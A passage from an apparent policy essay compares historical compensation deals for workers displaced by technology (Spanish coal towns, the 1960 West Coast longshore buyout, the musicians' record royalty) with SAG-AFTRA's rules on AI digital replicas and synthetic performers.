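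In Spain's April 2019 general election, the Socialists' vote share rose by about 1.8 percentage points more in 108 coal-mining municipalities than in 416 other municipalities in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel. Their support in the two groups had moved in parallel from 2008 to 2016, which makes it more likely that the agreement caused the difference. Comparing the coal-mining municipalities with the rest of Spain gave a similar estimate. The Socialist government gained votes in towns whose main industry it was closing, whereas American incumbents had lost votes where jobs went abroad.

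The Socialists' gain was no larger in towns where miners made up more of the population, so the payments to individual miners probably do not explain it. Investment in the towns may have mattered more, as may the unions, which held local meetings to explain the agreement and publicly endorsed the Socialists shortly before the election. The gain was larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 percent did. But the provinces may differ in many other ways, and three are too few to isolate the effect of unions.

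The voters were also judging a promise, because the election came months before the deadline for closing the mines and before the government could have spent most of the money. The 1.8 points therefore cannot show whether support would have survived late or missing payments. They also do not show how the towns would have voted if the mines had closed without an agreement, because the comparison is with towns that faced no closures.

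The talks also offer some evidence about pace. Union and business negotiators later said in interviews that the government had wanted to close the mines sooner than the negotiators did. They signed because of the support for miners and towns, and because they thought the minister had been honest with them. Their bargaining position was weak, though, because refusing the agreement would not have made the mines profitable or kept the subsidies. The Spanish government could also afford the deal, which might not be true if AI displaced workers in many occupations at once.

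### Whom voters blame for automation

Voters can blame a government for trade agreements and mine closures. Automation usually comes from thousands of separate employers, and politicians have talked about it far less, although it is thought to have displaced many more workers than trade has. By April 2020, Trump had mentioned "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29 tweets and "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528. If voters don't blame politicians for jobs lost to software, compensation can do less to reduce anger at incumbents. The vote studies therefore give no reliable estimate of how much payments would increase acceptance of AI. If AI becomes a national political issue and voters start to blame governments for its spread, the Spanish case will be a closer guide.

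Surveys on climate policy come closer to asking people whether they would accept a change if it came with compensation. Americans were more willing to support climate measures that included retraining for fossil-fuel workers. Residents of coal regions in the United States and India preferred spending that benefited the whole community to payments for the affected workers alone. Other research on compensation suggests that people see public projects as more appropriate than cash, which can look like a bribe. If so, a fund for towns that lose office work to AI might win more support than checks to the people laid off, even if the checks did more for those who lost the most.

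Survey answers about a hypothetical compensation package probably overstate its support, because respondents have not heard opponents campaign against it. Most respondents' own jobs are also not at stake, whereas union members voting on a contract with AI terms are deciding about their own work and pay.

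## The 1960 buyout of work rules on the US West Coast docks

Longshoremen on the US West Coast, who load and unload ships, had much more leverage than Spain's coal miners. After a strike in 1934, their union ran the hiring hall that sent men to jobs. The longshoremen had also won rules on how the jobs were done by stopping work, and employers often gave in to avoid delays to their ships.

In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, agreed to give up many of those work rules in a deal with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for shipping and cargo-handling companies. Their Mechanization and Modernization Agreement was a buyout, in which workers are paid to give up a job, a work rule or a right to object.

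### What the union sold

The old rules capped a sling load, the bundle that a winch lifts between dock and ship, at 2,100 pounds for many kinds of cargo. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers order heavier loads "within safe and practical limits" wherever the cargo or the way of handling it had changed. The cap remained only where longshoremen still built the loads as they had when the union negotiated it.

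Another rule required longshoremen to handle the same goods more than once. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), cargo that arrived by truck had to be placed on the pier and then on another pallet before it could be loaded onto the ship. The agreement ended this with the provision "There will be no multiple handling."

Employers had also been sending eight men into each ship's hold, where by custom four worked while four rested. The new minimum was four holdmen in a gang of nine. If the men had to move cargo by hand, the employer added two men for unloading or four for loading. The agreement also barred any reading of the contract that would "require the hiring of unnecessary men".

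The union also gave up much of its power to object. When the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employers could impose their own number while the dispute went to arbitration. Longshoremen had to keep working in the meantime unless they had a genuine health or safety complaint. If they stopped work in violation of the agreement, employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day, one day's share of the annual sum.

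### What the union received

In return, the employers contributed $29 million to a fund for "present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks", known as A men. This included $1.5 million they had already contributed under a 1959 contract and $5 million a year for five and a half years. The settlement also prohibited layoffs resulting from automation.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, at least $11 million of the fund was to top up wages when new methods, rather than a fall in trade, cut the average work in a port below 35 hours a week. Most of the rest paid for retirement, disability and death benefits. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 at 65, or retire at 62 and draw $220 a month for three years. The union and the employers could also jointly force men to retire at 62, in which case the men received an extra $100 a month.

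Split evenly, $29 million would have come to at most $2,300 for each of about 12,700 Class A men. They may have paid for some of it themselves. Lim (2015), in *Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen*, cites Max Kossoris, a government economist whom the employers hired to measure productivity. Kossoris thought the wage increase that came with the agreement was so small that the longshoremen were, in effect, contributing the $5 million a year themselves.

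Class A longshoremen approved the agreement by 7,882 votes to 3,695, the largest opposition to any contract since 1934. Los Angeles voted it down by 1,864 to 1,065. Because consent was collective, men who voted no still had to work under the new rules.

### Productivity, savings and jobs

*An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) tabulates the employers' annual figures. The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

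| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour (1960 = 100) | Labor cost per hour | Labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 100 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 140 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 240 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 561 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

The economist Paul Hartman, whose 1969 study Lim summarizes, attributed most of the early productivity gain to the end of multiple handling and of minimum crews on the dock, rather than to machines. Dock workers' hours had fallen by half by 1963. Hartman credited nearly all the productivity gain in dock work to dropping the rules, because goods that machines were already moving in 1960 could not otherwise have moved so much faster. Containers carried less than 15 percent of the cargo in 1966.

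By two estimates, the employers saved more than four times what they paid into the fund. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the savings at about $200 million over the life of the contract. A rough calculation from Keesling's table, which values the hours saved since 1960 at each year's hourly cost, gives about $130 million by the middle of 1966. Both figures probably overstate what the agreement was worth, since some of the improvement would have come without it. Wages also absorbed much of the gain. Hourly labor cost rose by 43 percent between 1960 and 1966, so employers were paying slightly more per ton at the end of the contract than at the start. The large fall in cost per ton came afterwards.

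In 1960 the employers preferred a fixed sum, partly because they doubted that anyone could easily measure their savings. In the 1966 negotiations they offered payments in proportion to their savings, but the union insisted on a fixed amount, which came to $34.5 million over five years. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967, later wrote that the employers had saved almost $600 million in labor costs and that the union would have done much better to accept the proportional payments.

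The promise of no layoffs held. The number of A men fell from 12,700 in 1959 to 10,607 in 1966 through death and retirement, while total hours rose because trade with Asia and the Vietnam War brought far more cargo through the ports. With so much work, the fund still held $13 million when the first agreement ended, and the union paid it out as bonuses of $1,200 a man. Longshoremen gave up the wage guarantee in the 1966 contract, just before they needed it. Hours worked fell by more than half over the next eleven years.

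### The men without a vote

The union and the employers created a second class of longshoreman while negotiating the buyout. In 1958 and 1959 they recruited more than a thousand partly registered "B men". A B man had to be available for work on at least 70 percent of days but could not join the union or vote on its contracts. B men chose from the jobs left by the fully registered A men, and casual workers, hired by the day, took the rest. In San Francisco about 60 percent of the 743 B men were young Black men, many of whom expected to become A men soon, as earlier recruits had. They did not know that the union's leaders and the employers had informally agreed to freeze promotions.

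Economists call this an insider-outsider problem, in which insiders with secure jobs negotiate terms that also apply to people with weaker claims or no job yet. The agreement excluded B men and casual workers from the fund, and their place in the line for work put them first to lose hours if cargo fell. Cargo did not fall during the 1960s. The number of B men grew from about 1,000 to 2,600 between 1959 and 1966, and casual workers' share of hours rose from less than 10 percent before 1968 to 16 percent in 1969.

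The outsiders got harder work instead. B men did most of the labor in the holds, where the heavier loads and smaller gangs had the most effect, while older A men more often worked on deck or on the dock. Weir (1967) reports in *B Men and Automation* that the longshore accident rate rose 20 percent in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. Weir was a fierce opponent of Bridges, but his accident figure comes from the union's San Francisco bulletin. In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 San Francisco B men from the register. More than 80 percent of them were Black, and according to Weir they were tried in secret and never told the charges. They spent eighteen years trying to clear their names.

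The bargain was fair to most of the older A men, who kept their jobs, earned more and could retire with a bonus. It was unfair to the B men, who bore the heaviest part of the change without a payment or a vote. It is hard to argue that the agreement cost the B men their jobs, since the employers had hired them partly to get through the transition, and those the union later promoted gained its full protection.

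The same objection can be made on behalf of people who had not yet been hired. Unlike an office worker who accepts a buyout and gives up her own job, the longshoremen sold rules that would have protected everyone who came after them. Carlsson quotes Eric Hoffer, a writer who was then working as a longshoreman: "This generation has no right to give away, or sell for money, conditions" that it had inherited. The reply is that no rule could have preserved those conditions forever, and a union that waited might have had less to sell.

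### Why the union demanded machines

In 1963 Bridges told the employers that the union would "push to make the addition of machines compulsory", even though machines would replace its members. With the old limits gone, an employer could raise output at no cost by ordering bigger loads and smaller gangs instead of buying forklifts. Longshoremen were getting the speedup without the equipment that was supposed to make the work lighter.

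Lim describes how this worked with coffee, which came in 154-pound sacks. Holdmen had been able to drag a rope sling to wherever the sacks lay, and they rarely lifted one above the waist. After the employers removed the men who sorted sacks on the dock, the holdmen had to sort the sacks and stack them on pallets. They now lifted many sacks from near their feet to head height, then moved a pallet weighing about a ton to the hatch opening.

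The employers hesitated to spend money on machines, so the union filed grievances over the lack of them. In June 1965 an arbitration ruling ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches, according to a passage from Marc Levinson's history of container shipping, *The Box*, quoted in Air Freight News (2023). Buying out the rules had at first given employers a substitute for machines, and they brought the machines in only under pressure from the workers. New equipment also brought new dangers. In 1965 a falling crane killed four San Francisco longshoremen and another worker.

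### The strike of 1971 and 1972

Acceptance of the agreement weakened over time. A men approved the second contract in 1966 by 6,488 votes to 3,985, but it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. Both Lim and Weir believe the contract would have lost overall if B men had been able to vote. That is possible but unlikely, because nearly all of the 2,617 B men would have had to vote against it.

The 1966 contract also let employers hire skilled equipment operators permanently, outside the union hall. The hall rotated work among longshoremen, many of whom feared that these "steady men" would depend on one company and weaken the union. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, union locals pressed members not to take the jobs.

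The 1960 sale covered rules about how longshoremen did their work, but not the movement of that work away from the docks, which became a problem with containers. Longshoremen used to handle each sack and box on the pier, but a container could be packed anywhere, and shipping companies increasingly sent that work to lower-paid workers elsewhere. Many of them belonged to the Teamsters, the union of truck drivers and warehouse workers. Container cargo on the West Coast grew from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970.

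On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen went on strike. The dispute centered on containers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* (1974). The union wanted its members to pack the containers and wanted a guarantee of a full week's work or pay. A court order sent the strikers back to work for several months, and the strike resumed in January 1972. It lasted 134 days in all, the longest longshore strike in the nation's history.

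The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to eligible A men and 18 hours to B men. Employers were to fund it partly with a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. The union had passed up this kind of continuing charge on substitution in 1960. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained to the labor board, and in May 1972 a federal judge ruled the tax illegal. The pay guarantee and the use of steady men survived, though an arbitrator limited how often a company could use the same man. Carlsson considers the final terms little better than the employers' first offer.

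The 1960 payment won acceptance of new work methods for about a decade, though never from everyone. It did not settle how longshoremen would be treated when a more powerful technology arrived, so the union had to bargain again.

### The East Coast's continuing claim

Longshoremen on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, whose members resisted the new methods for longer. In *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, Stowe counted a strike and a federal injunction at every contract renewal in the decade to 1966. Time's *They’d Rather Strike Than Work* reported that members rejected one contract and walked out, although the union's leader, Teddy Gleason, had recommended it and called it the best in the union's history.

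The union eventually obtained payments that continued as long as the machines were in use. In 1960 arbitrators in New York allowed containers in return for a royalty of 35 cents to $1 a ton, depending on the type of ship. New York longshoremen then won a guaranteed annual income of 1,600 hours' pay, later raised to 2,080, a full working year. In *New York Shipping Association, Inc*, a 1974 appeals court opinion, Friendly describes the 1968 New York contract as the union accepting mechanization in return for benefits that made up for lost work.

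A royalty should slow substitution more than a fixed sum, because an employer owes more each time it uses the machine. The West Coast companies owed $5 million a year no matter how many men they replaced. But a royalty of a dollar a ton was small compared with the savings. According to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, containers cut the longshore labor on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. If the West Coast's 1960 labor cost of $4.94 a ton had fallen in the same proportion, an employer would have saved about $4.50 a ton and kept about $3.50 of it after paying the royalty. Ships and cranes also cost money, but a royalty of that size would rarely have changed the decision whether to mechanize.

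The income guarantee could have slowed mechanization more, since a company saves nothing by replacing a man if it must keep paying him. But employers' associations financed these benefits jointly, so a company that mechanized kept its savings and shared the cost of the idle men with its competitors. It therefore had much more reason to mechanize than a firm that must compensate each worker it replaces.

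Employment figures do not show that the continuing claim protected jobs. Between 1960 and 1970, the number of registered longshoremen fell by 10 percent on the West Coast, from 16,002 to 14,381, and by 35 percent on the East and Gulf coasts, from 27,998 to 18,197. Growing trade with Asia helped the West Coast, so the gap does not isolate the effects of the two bargains. Fairley believed that technology would have advanced more slowly on the West Coast without the 1960 agreement, and he cited the East Coast's strikes. In his account, the East Coast lost time because of conflict over the terms, not because the royalty made containers too expensive.

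Kagan also attributes the differences in efficiency and cost between American and Dutch ports largely to American union restrictions. American longshoremen captured a larger share of the gains from mechanization than Dutch dockworkers did, but container terminals in Rotterdam were more efficient and cheaper to use.

The two coasts now differ most in how far employers may automate terminals. The ILWU agreed in 2008 to let West Coast employers automate terminals in return for benefits, according to a March 2025 statement by the Pacific Maritime Association. The contract acknowledges that robotic terminals displace longshoremen, gives the union the work of maintaining the equipment, and still guarantees a weekly income to registered workers who cannot get full-time work. East and Gulf Coast longshoremen struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that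 continues a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers there may bring in other labor-saving equipment but must create new jobs when they do.

The continuing payments therefore seem to have slowed change hardly more than the one-time sale did. Strikes slowed change for a time, and the ban on full automation rules out terminals that employers in Los Angeles and Long Beach are free to build. The ban also protects future longshoremen, whom the 1960 fund left out, but shippers and their customers pay for any efficiency the ports give up.

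## The royalty on records that paid displaced musicians

Musicians won a royalty on the technology that replaced them well before East Coast longshoremen did. In 1943 Decca Records agreed to pay the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main union of instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, a small sum for every record it sold. About 600 companies eventually signed similar contracts. The union used the money to hire musicians, most of whom had never worked for a record company, to play free public concerts.

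### From the theater pit to the jukebox

The largest loss of work came from sound film. In 1926, theaters employed about 22,000 musicians to accompany silent films, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953). A 15-piece orchestra earning $60 a week each cost a theater $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large theater had a one-time cost of about $15,000. By 1930 fewer than 14,000 musicians still had theater jobs, and the number later settled at around 5,000. Recording film music created only about 200 new jobs. Leiter's figures imply a loss of about 17,000 theater jobs. The American Federation of Musicians' own history, *125 Years*, says 22,000 musicians lost their jobs, but that is the total number employed in 1926.

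Joseph Weber, the union's president, thought no union could block a new technology for good. Instead of striking, he spent nearly $1 million on a campaign against "canned music". More than three million people sent in coupons supporting the campaign, but theaters went on installing sound equipment.

Radio stations and jukebox owners replaced live players with phonograph records that musicians themselves had made. By the 1940s music filled nearly 75 percent of radio time, and less than half of it was live. Performers had no legal claim on these uses of their records. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave rights to composers but not to performers, and in 1940 the courts held that a performer's rights in a recording ended once the record was sold. A "Home Use Only" label therefore could not keep a record off the air, as Mars (2016), a union lawyer, explains in *The Silence Was Deafening*.

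James Petrillo, who became the union's president that year, had been making the musicians' case since 1929. He argued that a musician who made a record was building the machine that would put him out of work, unlike the iceman, who had not invented the refrigerator.

### The ban of 1942 and the price of ending it

On August 1, 1942, AFM members stopped making records for commercial sale. Petrillo was targeting the radio stations, but it was the record companies that needed his members in the studio. In a Gallup poll that summer, 73 percent of Americans wanted the government to take legal action to stop him, and 12 percent did not. The companies kept releasing stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac would have limited their output anyway.

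In February 1943 the union offered to resume recording if the companies paid a fee on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to support people they had never employed. Decca gave in that September. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, while the union defied the National War Labor Board and turned down a personal appeal from President Roosevelt. By then Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor so that he could record for Decca too.

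The royalty ran from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record, or between 0.7 and 2.5 percent of the price. It barely affected the businesses that were replacing live players. About 80 percent of records went to people who played them at home, 19 percent to jukeboxes and 1 percent to radio stations. Most of the royalty therefore came from home sales, which Petrillo did not object to. Because record prices did not rise, the settlement cost radio stations nothing, and a station could still buy a record once and play it for as long as it lasted.

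A substitution fee would have charged the station or the jukebox owner for each use. Leiter describes a proposal to make this possible by having record companies lease their records instead of selling them, so that they kept control over how businesses used them. The companies that made special discs for broadcasting already leased theirs, and paid the union 3 percent of their revenue from the discs that stations could play repeatedly. But record companies went on selling outright.

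The royalty did not slow recording. Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956) shows that the sales on which companies owed it rose every year, from $150.6 million in 1949 to $178 million in 1954. The recording ban had more effect on live work while it lasted. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which now spends the royalty, reports that musicians found more work on live radio during the ban because broadcasters could not get new records. Those gains did not last, and in 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed stations employed musicians all year round.

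The Lea Act of 1946 caused part of the decline in radio work by making it a crime to pressure a station into hiring more musicians than it needed. The union had been doing this, often by requiring stations to pay "standby" musicians who did not play. The act took away the union's main way of protecting radio jobs and left it with the royalty.

### Why the union lost control of the fund

Between 1943 and 1947 the companies paid about $4.5 million into the union's Recording and Transcription Fund. The union spent almost all of it on concerts in places such as schools and veterans' hospitals, and its city branches chose the players. Critics feared that other unions would demand royalties too, and members of Congress objected to welfare funds that union officers could spend as they liked.

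The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it a crime for an employer to pay money to a representative of its employees. Congress allowed an exception for welfare funds that the union and employers ran jointly, but only if the money went to the contributing employers' own workers and their families. A fund for displaced musicians could hardly meet that condition, because it was meant to help people the record companies did not employ.

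The companies stopped paying at the end of 1947, and on January 1, 1948, the union stopped recording again. Petrillo announced that his members would never make another record, but by September he was negotiating. The union had struck in 1942 to protest the effect of records on live music, but by 1948 it was largely fighting to keep its income from records.

The settlement of December 1948 put the money into an independent trust, the Music Performance Trust Fund. The companies chose the trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had run a radio station and bargained against the union for broadcasters. Petrillo accepted him. The agreement required Rosenbaum to act "on the sole basis of the public interest" and to hire musicians whether or not they belonged to the union. Senator Robert Taft, the law's main author, said that the plan did not violate it.

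Some record company shareholders sued anyway. In *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (1959), a federal district court in New York upheld the trust because Rosenbaum did not represent any employees. But the judge's account shows that the union still had a good deal of influence over the trust. Rosenbaum had asked the Red Cross, the Rotary Clubs and other groups to recommend concerts, but none wanted the work, so he relied on the union's locals. By the middle of 1958 he had paid $288,146 to musicians outside the union, about 2 percent of his total payments.

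The law changed what the money was for. The trust existed to give the public free music, so displaced musicians had no right to any of the money. Musicians received money only if someone recommended them for a concert and Rosenbaum approved it.

### The revolt in Los Angeles

The musicians who played on the records received no share of the royalty. Record companies paid them a flat fee per session, $41.25 for three hours under the 1946 rates, regardless of how many copies sold. Petrillo thought they were well paid and that the royalty should go to musicians who had lost work to records.

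That is a strong argument for the original royalty. A pianist who lost a job to a jukebox had never agreed to the recordings, whereas the musicians who made them had agreed and been paid. But the recording musicians had given up two years of sessions to win the royalty, and in the 1950s the union began taking money that would otherwise have gone to them.

*For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997), published by the recording musicians' own association, tells this part of the story from their side. In 1954 the record companies agreed to a 10 percent raise, the first in eight years, and the union directed all of it to the trust. Union officials said that members contributed nothing, because the companies made the payments. The Los Angeles local rightly called that a technicality, since a company bargaining over the total cost of a session has little reason to care whether the last 10 percent goes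 to the player or to a fund. The West Coast longshoremen may have paid for part of their own buyout in the same way.

In June 1955 the union also redirected a $25 payment to the trust. Musicians had been receiving this payment whenever a studio sold television a film they had played on. By one estimate, the change cost Los Angeles musicians $2.5 million in nine months.

The charge on television did the most damage. From 1951, a producer who hired union musicians to record music for a filmed show had to pay the trust 5 percent of the show's budget, or $2,500 on a $50,000 episode, before hiring anyone. Most producers refused and instead bought libraries of music recorded in England, Germany and Mexico, which they could reuse. By 1955, four-fifths of filmed television shows used recordings made abroad. The royalty on records had been too small to change what employers did. The television charge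 was large enough, but it led producers to replace American recording musicians with foreign ones, and the theater and radio players whom the trust was supposed to help got no jobs back.

Recording musicians could not vote the policy down, and decisions about their earnings fell to a majority who rarely or never recorded. The Los Angeles local had 16,500 of the union's 260,000 members. Hundreds of small locals supported Petrillo and received grants from the trust, and many of their members earned their living at something else. On the West Coast docks, by contrast, the longshoremen with secure jobs had voted themselves a fund and left out the B men.

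In February 1956 about 2,800 members of the Los Angeles local met at the Hollywood Palladium, shouted their president out of office and replaced him with Cecil Read, a studio trumpeter. The union expelled Read that summer. He and his supporters sued, and the union eventually settled four lawsuits for about $3.5 million. In 1958, during a strike against the film studios, Read's group formed a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. That July it won the right to represent the studios' musicians by 580 votes to 484. Petrillo had already announced his retirement.

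The Guild dropped the 5 percent charge and got the studios to promise at least one recording session for every 13 episodes. Within two years, foreign recordings had almost disappeared from American television. That suggests the charge had driven the work abroad, although the guaranteed sessions and a separate AFM contract promising $2 million in wages also helped bring it back.

The AFM won back the studios in 1960 by 473 votes to 408. By then it had adopted many of the Guild's ideas. It had started a pension plan for freelance musicians, ended the television charge and returned a 21 percent raise on records from the trust to the players. In September 1961 its new president, Herman Kenin, promised to negotiate for half of the trust's record royalty to go to the musicians who had made the records, and to let musicians vote on their own contracts. The Guild then dissolved.

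Recording musicians still receive this money through a separate pool, the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund. Under the recording contract in the American Federation of Musicians' *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026), record companies must pay a small percentage of sales and streaming revenue into several funds, but owe no further payment directly to the musicians on a track.

### Whether the royalty won acceptance

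The royalty ended the union's fight against records. The AFM came close to a third recording ban during its 1953 contract talks (Variety, *Recording Ban Looms*, 1953), but that dispute was over money. Leiter, writing that year, thought the union had accepted that it could not permanently stop technological progress.

By then the union had few alternatives, because it could not stop stations from playing records they owned and the Lea Act had taken away its power to make them hire. As on the docks, each new technology reopened the bargaining, and the union's acceptance of records did not carry over to television. Petrillo kept his members off television from 1945 to 1948 because he feared that stations would film a band once and show it repeatedly. He let them return under contracts that restricted such reruns, and then asked for the 5 percent charge on filmed shows.

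### How much reached the displaced

The table shows what the fund spent or received and how many free concerts it supported. The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Money | Free concerts | Money per concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–49, under the union | $4.5 million in all | nearly 19,000 | about $240 |
| 1955, under the trustee | $2.1 million | over 23,000 | about $90 |
| Early 1980s, the peak | over $20 million a year | 55,000 | about $360 |
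| Year to April 2025 | $4.7 million | 4,728 | about $1,000 |

The figures for the early 1980s come from The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up*, and the $360 is based on the assumption that the 55,000 concerts took place in a single year.

The payments to each musician were small. When the union first divided up its fund in 1947, most locals received $10.43 per member. According to Mars, the fund paid 45,000 musicians, which would be about $100 each over three years. In its first ten years the trust made more than 1.35 million payments, averaging about $12. A 1956 Reader's Digest article that Burlingame quotes criticized the trust for spreading its money over 179,000 people at $11.60 each a year. Variety, however, gave 179,000 as the number of jobs, and the trustee mailed a separate check for each performance, so someone who played ten concerts would have earned about $116, less than the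 pay for three recording sessions.

The lost work had paid far more than the union's fund did. Theater musicians earned about $52 a week on average in 1929, so the 17,000 jobs that disappeared had paid roughly $46 million a year. The fund spent about $1.5 million a year in the late 1940s, or 3 percent of that. Its $20 million a year in the early 1980s would have been worth less than $4 million at 1929 prices, or about 8 percent. Sound film and the Depression had destroyed most of those jobs, so this comparison is harsh on the record companies. But the fund was also small compared with the pay for radio work, which records did threaten. Radio stations paid musicians about $18 million in 1949.

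The money also often went to musicians who had not been displaced. The union divided it among locals mainly by number of members, regardless of how many had lost work, and recipients did not have to show that a machine had taken their job. A full-time theater organist who had lost their job could receive the same $12 as a machinist who played the trumpet on weekends. In 1947 only about 32,400 of the union's 216,000 members lived entirely on their earnings from music. Many of the others had different occupations, and Burlingame describes dentists, merchants and machinists among the beneficiaries. Some members complained that locals gave the concerts to favorites, though Leiter thought many of these complaints came from people with a grudge.

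Over time, less of the money went to live concerts. The 1961 agreement promised half the royalty to the recording musicians, and the union made further concessions in the 1980s. By the 2000s the trust received 0.2 percent of record revenue and was running out of money as album sales fell. Streaming has since revived it, and the number of concerts rose from 2,542 in the year to April 2022 to 4,728 in the year to April 2025. The Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that three companies supplied about 97 percent of the royalty income. A grant for a classical soloist averaged about $235. Adjusted for inflation, the year's grants came to less than a tenth of what the trust had received annually in the early 1980s.

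The loose rules of the musicians' fund did have one advantage, because they let it hire people who had taken up an instrument after the theater orchestras were gone and so had never had a job to lose. Trade Adjustment Assistance covered only workers who had been laid off, and the longshoremen's fund covered only registered longshoremen. A proposed fee on AI actors would work like the musicians' fund, charging for the use of the technology and spending the money on performers in general.

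## Consent and pay for actors' digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA, the union for performers in American film, television, radio and advertising, treats digital replicas and synthetic performers differently in its contracts. An actor can refuse to be copied or agree for a price, but with a synthetic performer there is no one to ask for consent. The union has therefore tried to make producers pay for using synthetic performers or show a good reason for using them. Advertisers agreed to something close to such a fee in 2025, but the film studios refused the union's request for one in 2026.

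### The 2023 terms

Actors struck the studios for nearly four months in 2023, after talks had broken down partly over AI. The settlement, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), took effect that November and expired on June 30, 2026. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, explains the settlement's rules on replicas. A producer who wanted to scan an actor had to ask at least 48 hours before the scan, or at the time of hiring if the actor was hired later than that. Consent hidden in fine print did not count, and the producer had to give a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica would do. The producer owned the replica, but had to get the actor's consent again, and in most cases pay again, before using it in another film or show.

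Some actors have their own digital replica, which they can license to a producer who has not otherwise hired them. The 2023 terms required the producer to get the actor's consent and contribute to the union's benefit plans, but set no minimum price.

The 2023 terms had other gaps. Producers could use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without asking the actor. They could also keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had agreed to that use before the strike began. To use a synthetic performer, they only had to notify the union and bargain over what, if anything, to give in return.

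### The 2025 commercials contract

SAG-AFTRA (2025) went further in its contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and advertising agencies. Members approved the deal with 96.9 percent of the vote.

Actors in commercials earn a session fee for making an advertisement and use fees for as long as it runs. An advertiser that uses a replica in place of the actor owes 1.5 session fees for each new commercial, plus the same use fees as if the actor had come to the set. It can count one of the session fees toward the use fees, but must also pay for any time the actor spends being scanned. A star whose contract already pays enough to cover the extra commercial may get nothing more for the session.

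An actor can agree in advance to appear by replica in future commercials, as long as they are for the same advertiser and product line and production starts while the advertiser still has the right to run the original, usually within 24 months. The contract gives the example of an actor who agrees to "float" through a house to show how light a yogurt is. That consent also covers a later commercial in which the replica rides a magic carpet, but not one in which it meditates on a mountain. If the actor dies, the advertiser can still make the magic carpet commercial without further permission, but needs the estate's permission to make the mountain commercial.

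When a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human actor in an on-camera principal role, the contract requires the advertiser to pay 1.5 session fees, benefit contributions and the use fees that a human in the role would have earned. If the advertiser created the synthetic performer by putting a real actor's name, picture or recording into the AI system, it also needs that actor's consent and must pay the actor at least one session fee.

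The money for the synthetic performer goes to the union's health and pension plans, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary for members (2025). No actor receives it directly, and it would be hard to decide who should, because nobody was cast in the role.

The fee is fixed only when a human actor also appears in the commercial. If every performer is synthetic, the advertiser and the union negotiate "the amount of the contribution, if any". The advertisers' negotiators included "if any" in their account of the deal, *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), but the union's summary omitted those words.

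### One commercial in numbers

The table shows the cost of one on-camera role in a commercial that runs for a year on streaming services. It uses the minimum rates for April 2026 to March 2027 published by XR, a company that serves advertisers: $855.20 for the session, $10,000 for the year's use, and benefit contributions of 23.5 percent. Advertisers that bargain through the Joint Policy Committee contribute 19.95 percent. The table leaves out the holding fees that keep a commercial available, which would be the same in all three cases.

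| | Actor in person | Actor's replica | Synthetic performer alongside a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fees | $855 | $1,283 | $1,283 |
| One year of streaming use | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Session fee counted toward use | −$855 | −$855 | $0 |
| Benefit contributions | $2,350 | $2,450 | $301 |
| Advertiser's total | $12,350 | $12,878 | $11,584 |
| Amount an actor receives | $10,000 | $10,428 | $0 |

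Using the replica costs the advertiser $528 more than hiring the actor in person, or about 4 percent. An advertiser could easily save that much on travel, meals and studio time. The extra half session fee matters more in a short campaign. For four weeks of streaming, the actor would earn $1,300 in person and $1,728 by replica, a third more. The price therefore discourages replicas in small campaigns but hardly affects large ones.

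The cost of the synthetic performer depends on how an arbitrator would read a badly drafted sentence. In the table, the advertiser owes the use fees in full but owes benefit contributions only on the session fees, which makes the synthetic performer $766 cheaper than a human. The sentence could also mean that contributions are due on the use fees, for a total of about $13,900, or that the use fees count only toward the calculation of the contributions, for a total of about $3,900. SAG-AFTRA (2025) told members that the deal had "removed economic advantages for the use of synthetic performers", which is clearly true only if the total is $13,900.

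Removing the last human actor could save the advertiser much more. A commercial with one human and one synthetic performer would cost $23,934 at the table's rates. If both were synthetic, the advertiser would owe whatever it negotiated with the union, which could be nothing. The contract forbids using synthetic performers "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". But the union would have to prove the motive, and an advertiser that broke the rule would owe the benefit plans only what a human would have earned.

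### What the 2026 film and television agreement added

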